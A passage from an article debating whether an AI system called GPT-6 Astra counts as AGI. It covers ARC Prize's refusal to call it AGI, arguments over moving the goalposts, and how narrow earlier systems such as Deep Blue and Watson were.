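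ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, noted that the foundation had warned at the benchmark's launch that a full score would not prove AGI. The games are closed and deterministic, meaning that nothing outside the game matters and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's score is strong evidence of efficiency in games of this kind, but it provides little evidence about other skills people can learn, such as calming an angry customer or managing a warehouse.

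### Who moved the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, and they can point to a long list of things AI has done that people said it never would. Todd gives the recent example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who in July 2025 predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

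Marcus was wrong about that, but making a bad forecast is not the same as moving the goalposts, which means accepting a feat as sufficient and then withdrawing that acceptance once a machine achieves it. ARC Prize gave its warning before any model had come near a full score. Marcus has also stood by the ten tasks he drew up with Brundage. In 2025 he correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of that year.

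Metaculus is a clearer case because it relabeled its 2020 definition of AGI as "weakly general AI". Forecasters had good reasons to want a harder definition, but anyone who had taken the original title literally could fairly complain.

Sceptics counter that each test proved narrower than its promoters claimed. They were right about Deep Blue and the Winograd questions but wrong about the Olympiad, because AI soon progressed from gold-medal scores to top-level research.

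Deep Blue and Watson were each built for a single contest, so winning it was almost no evidence that they could do other tasks. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, can solve research-level mathematics, learn an unfamiliar game and draft legal documents, so it is inaccurate to call it a narrow program. The sceptics' better argument now is that nobody has run Astra through most of the tests on AGI Society's list, and that it fails more often than it succeeds on some of the office work it has tried.
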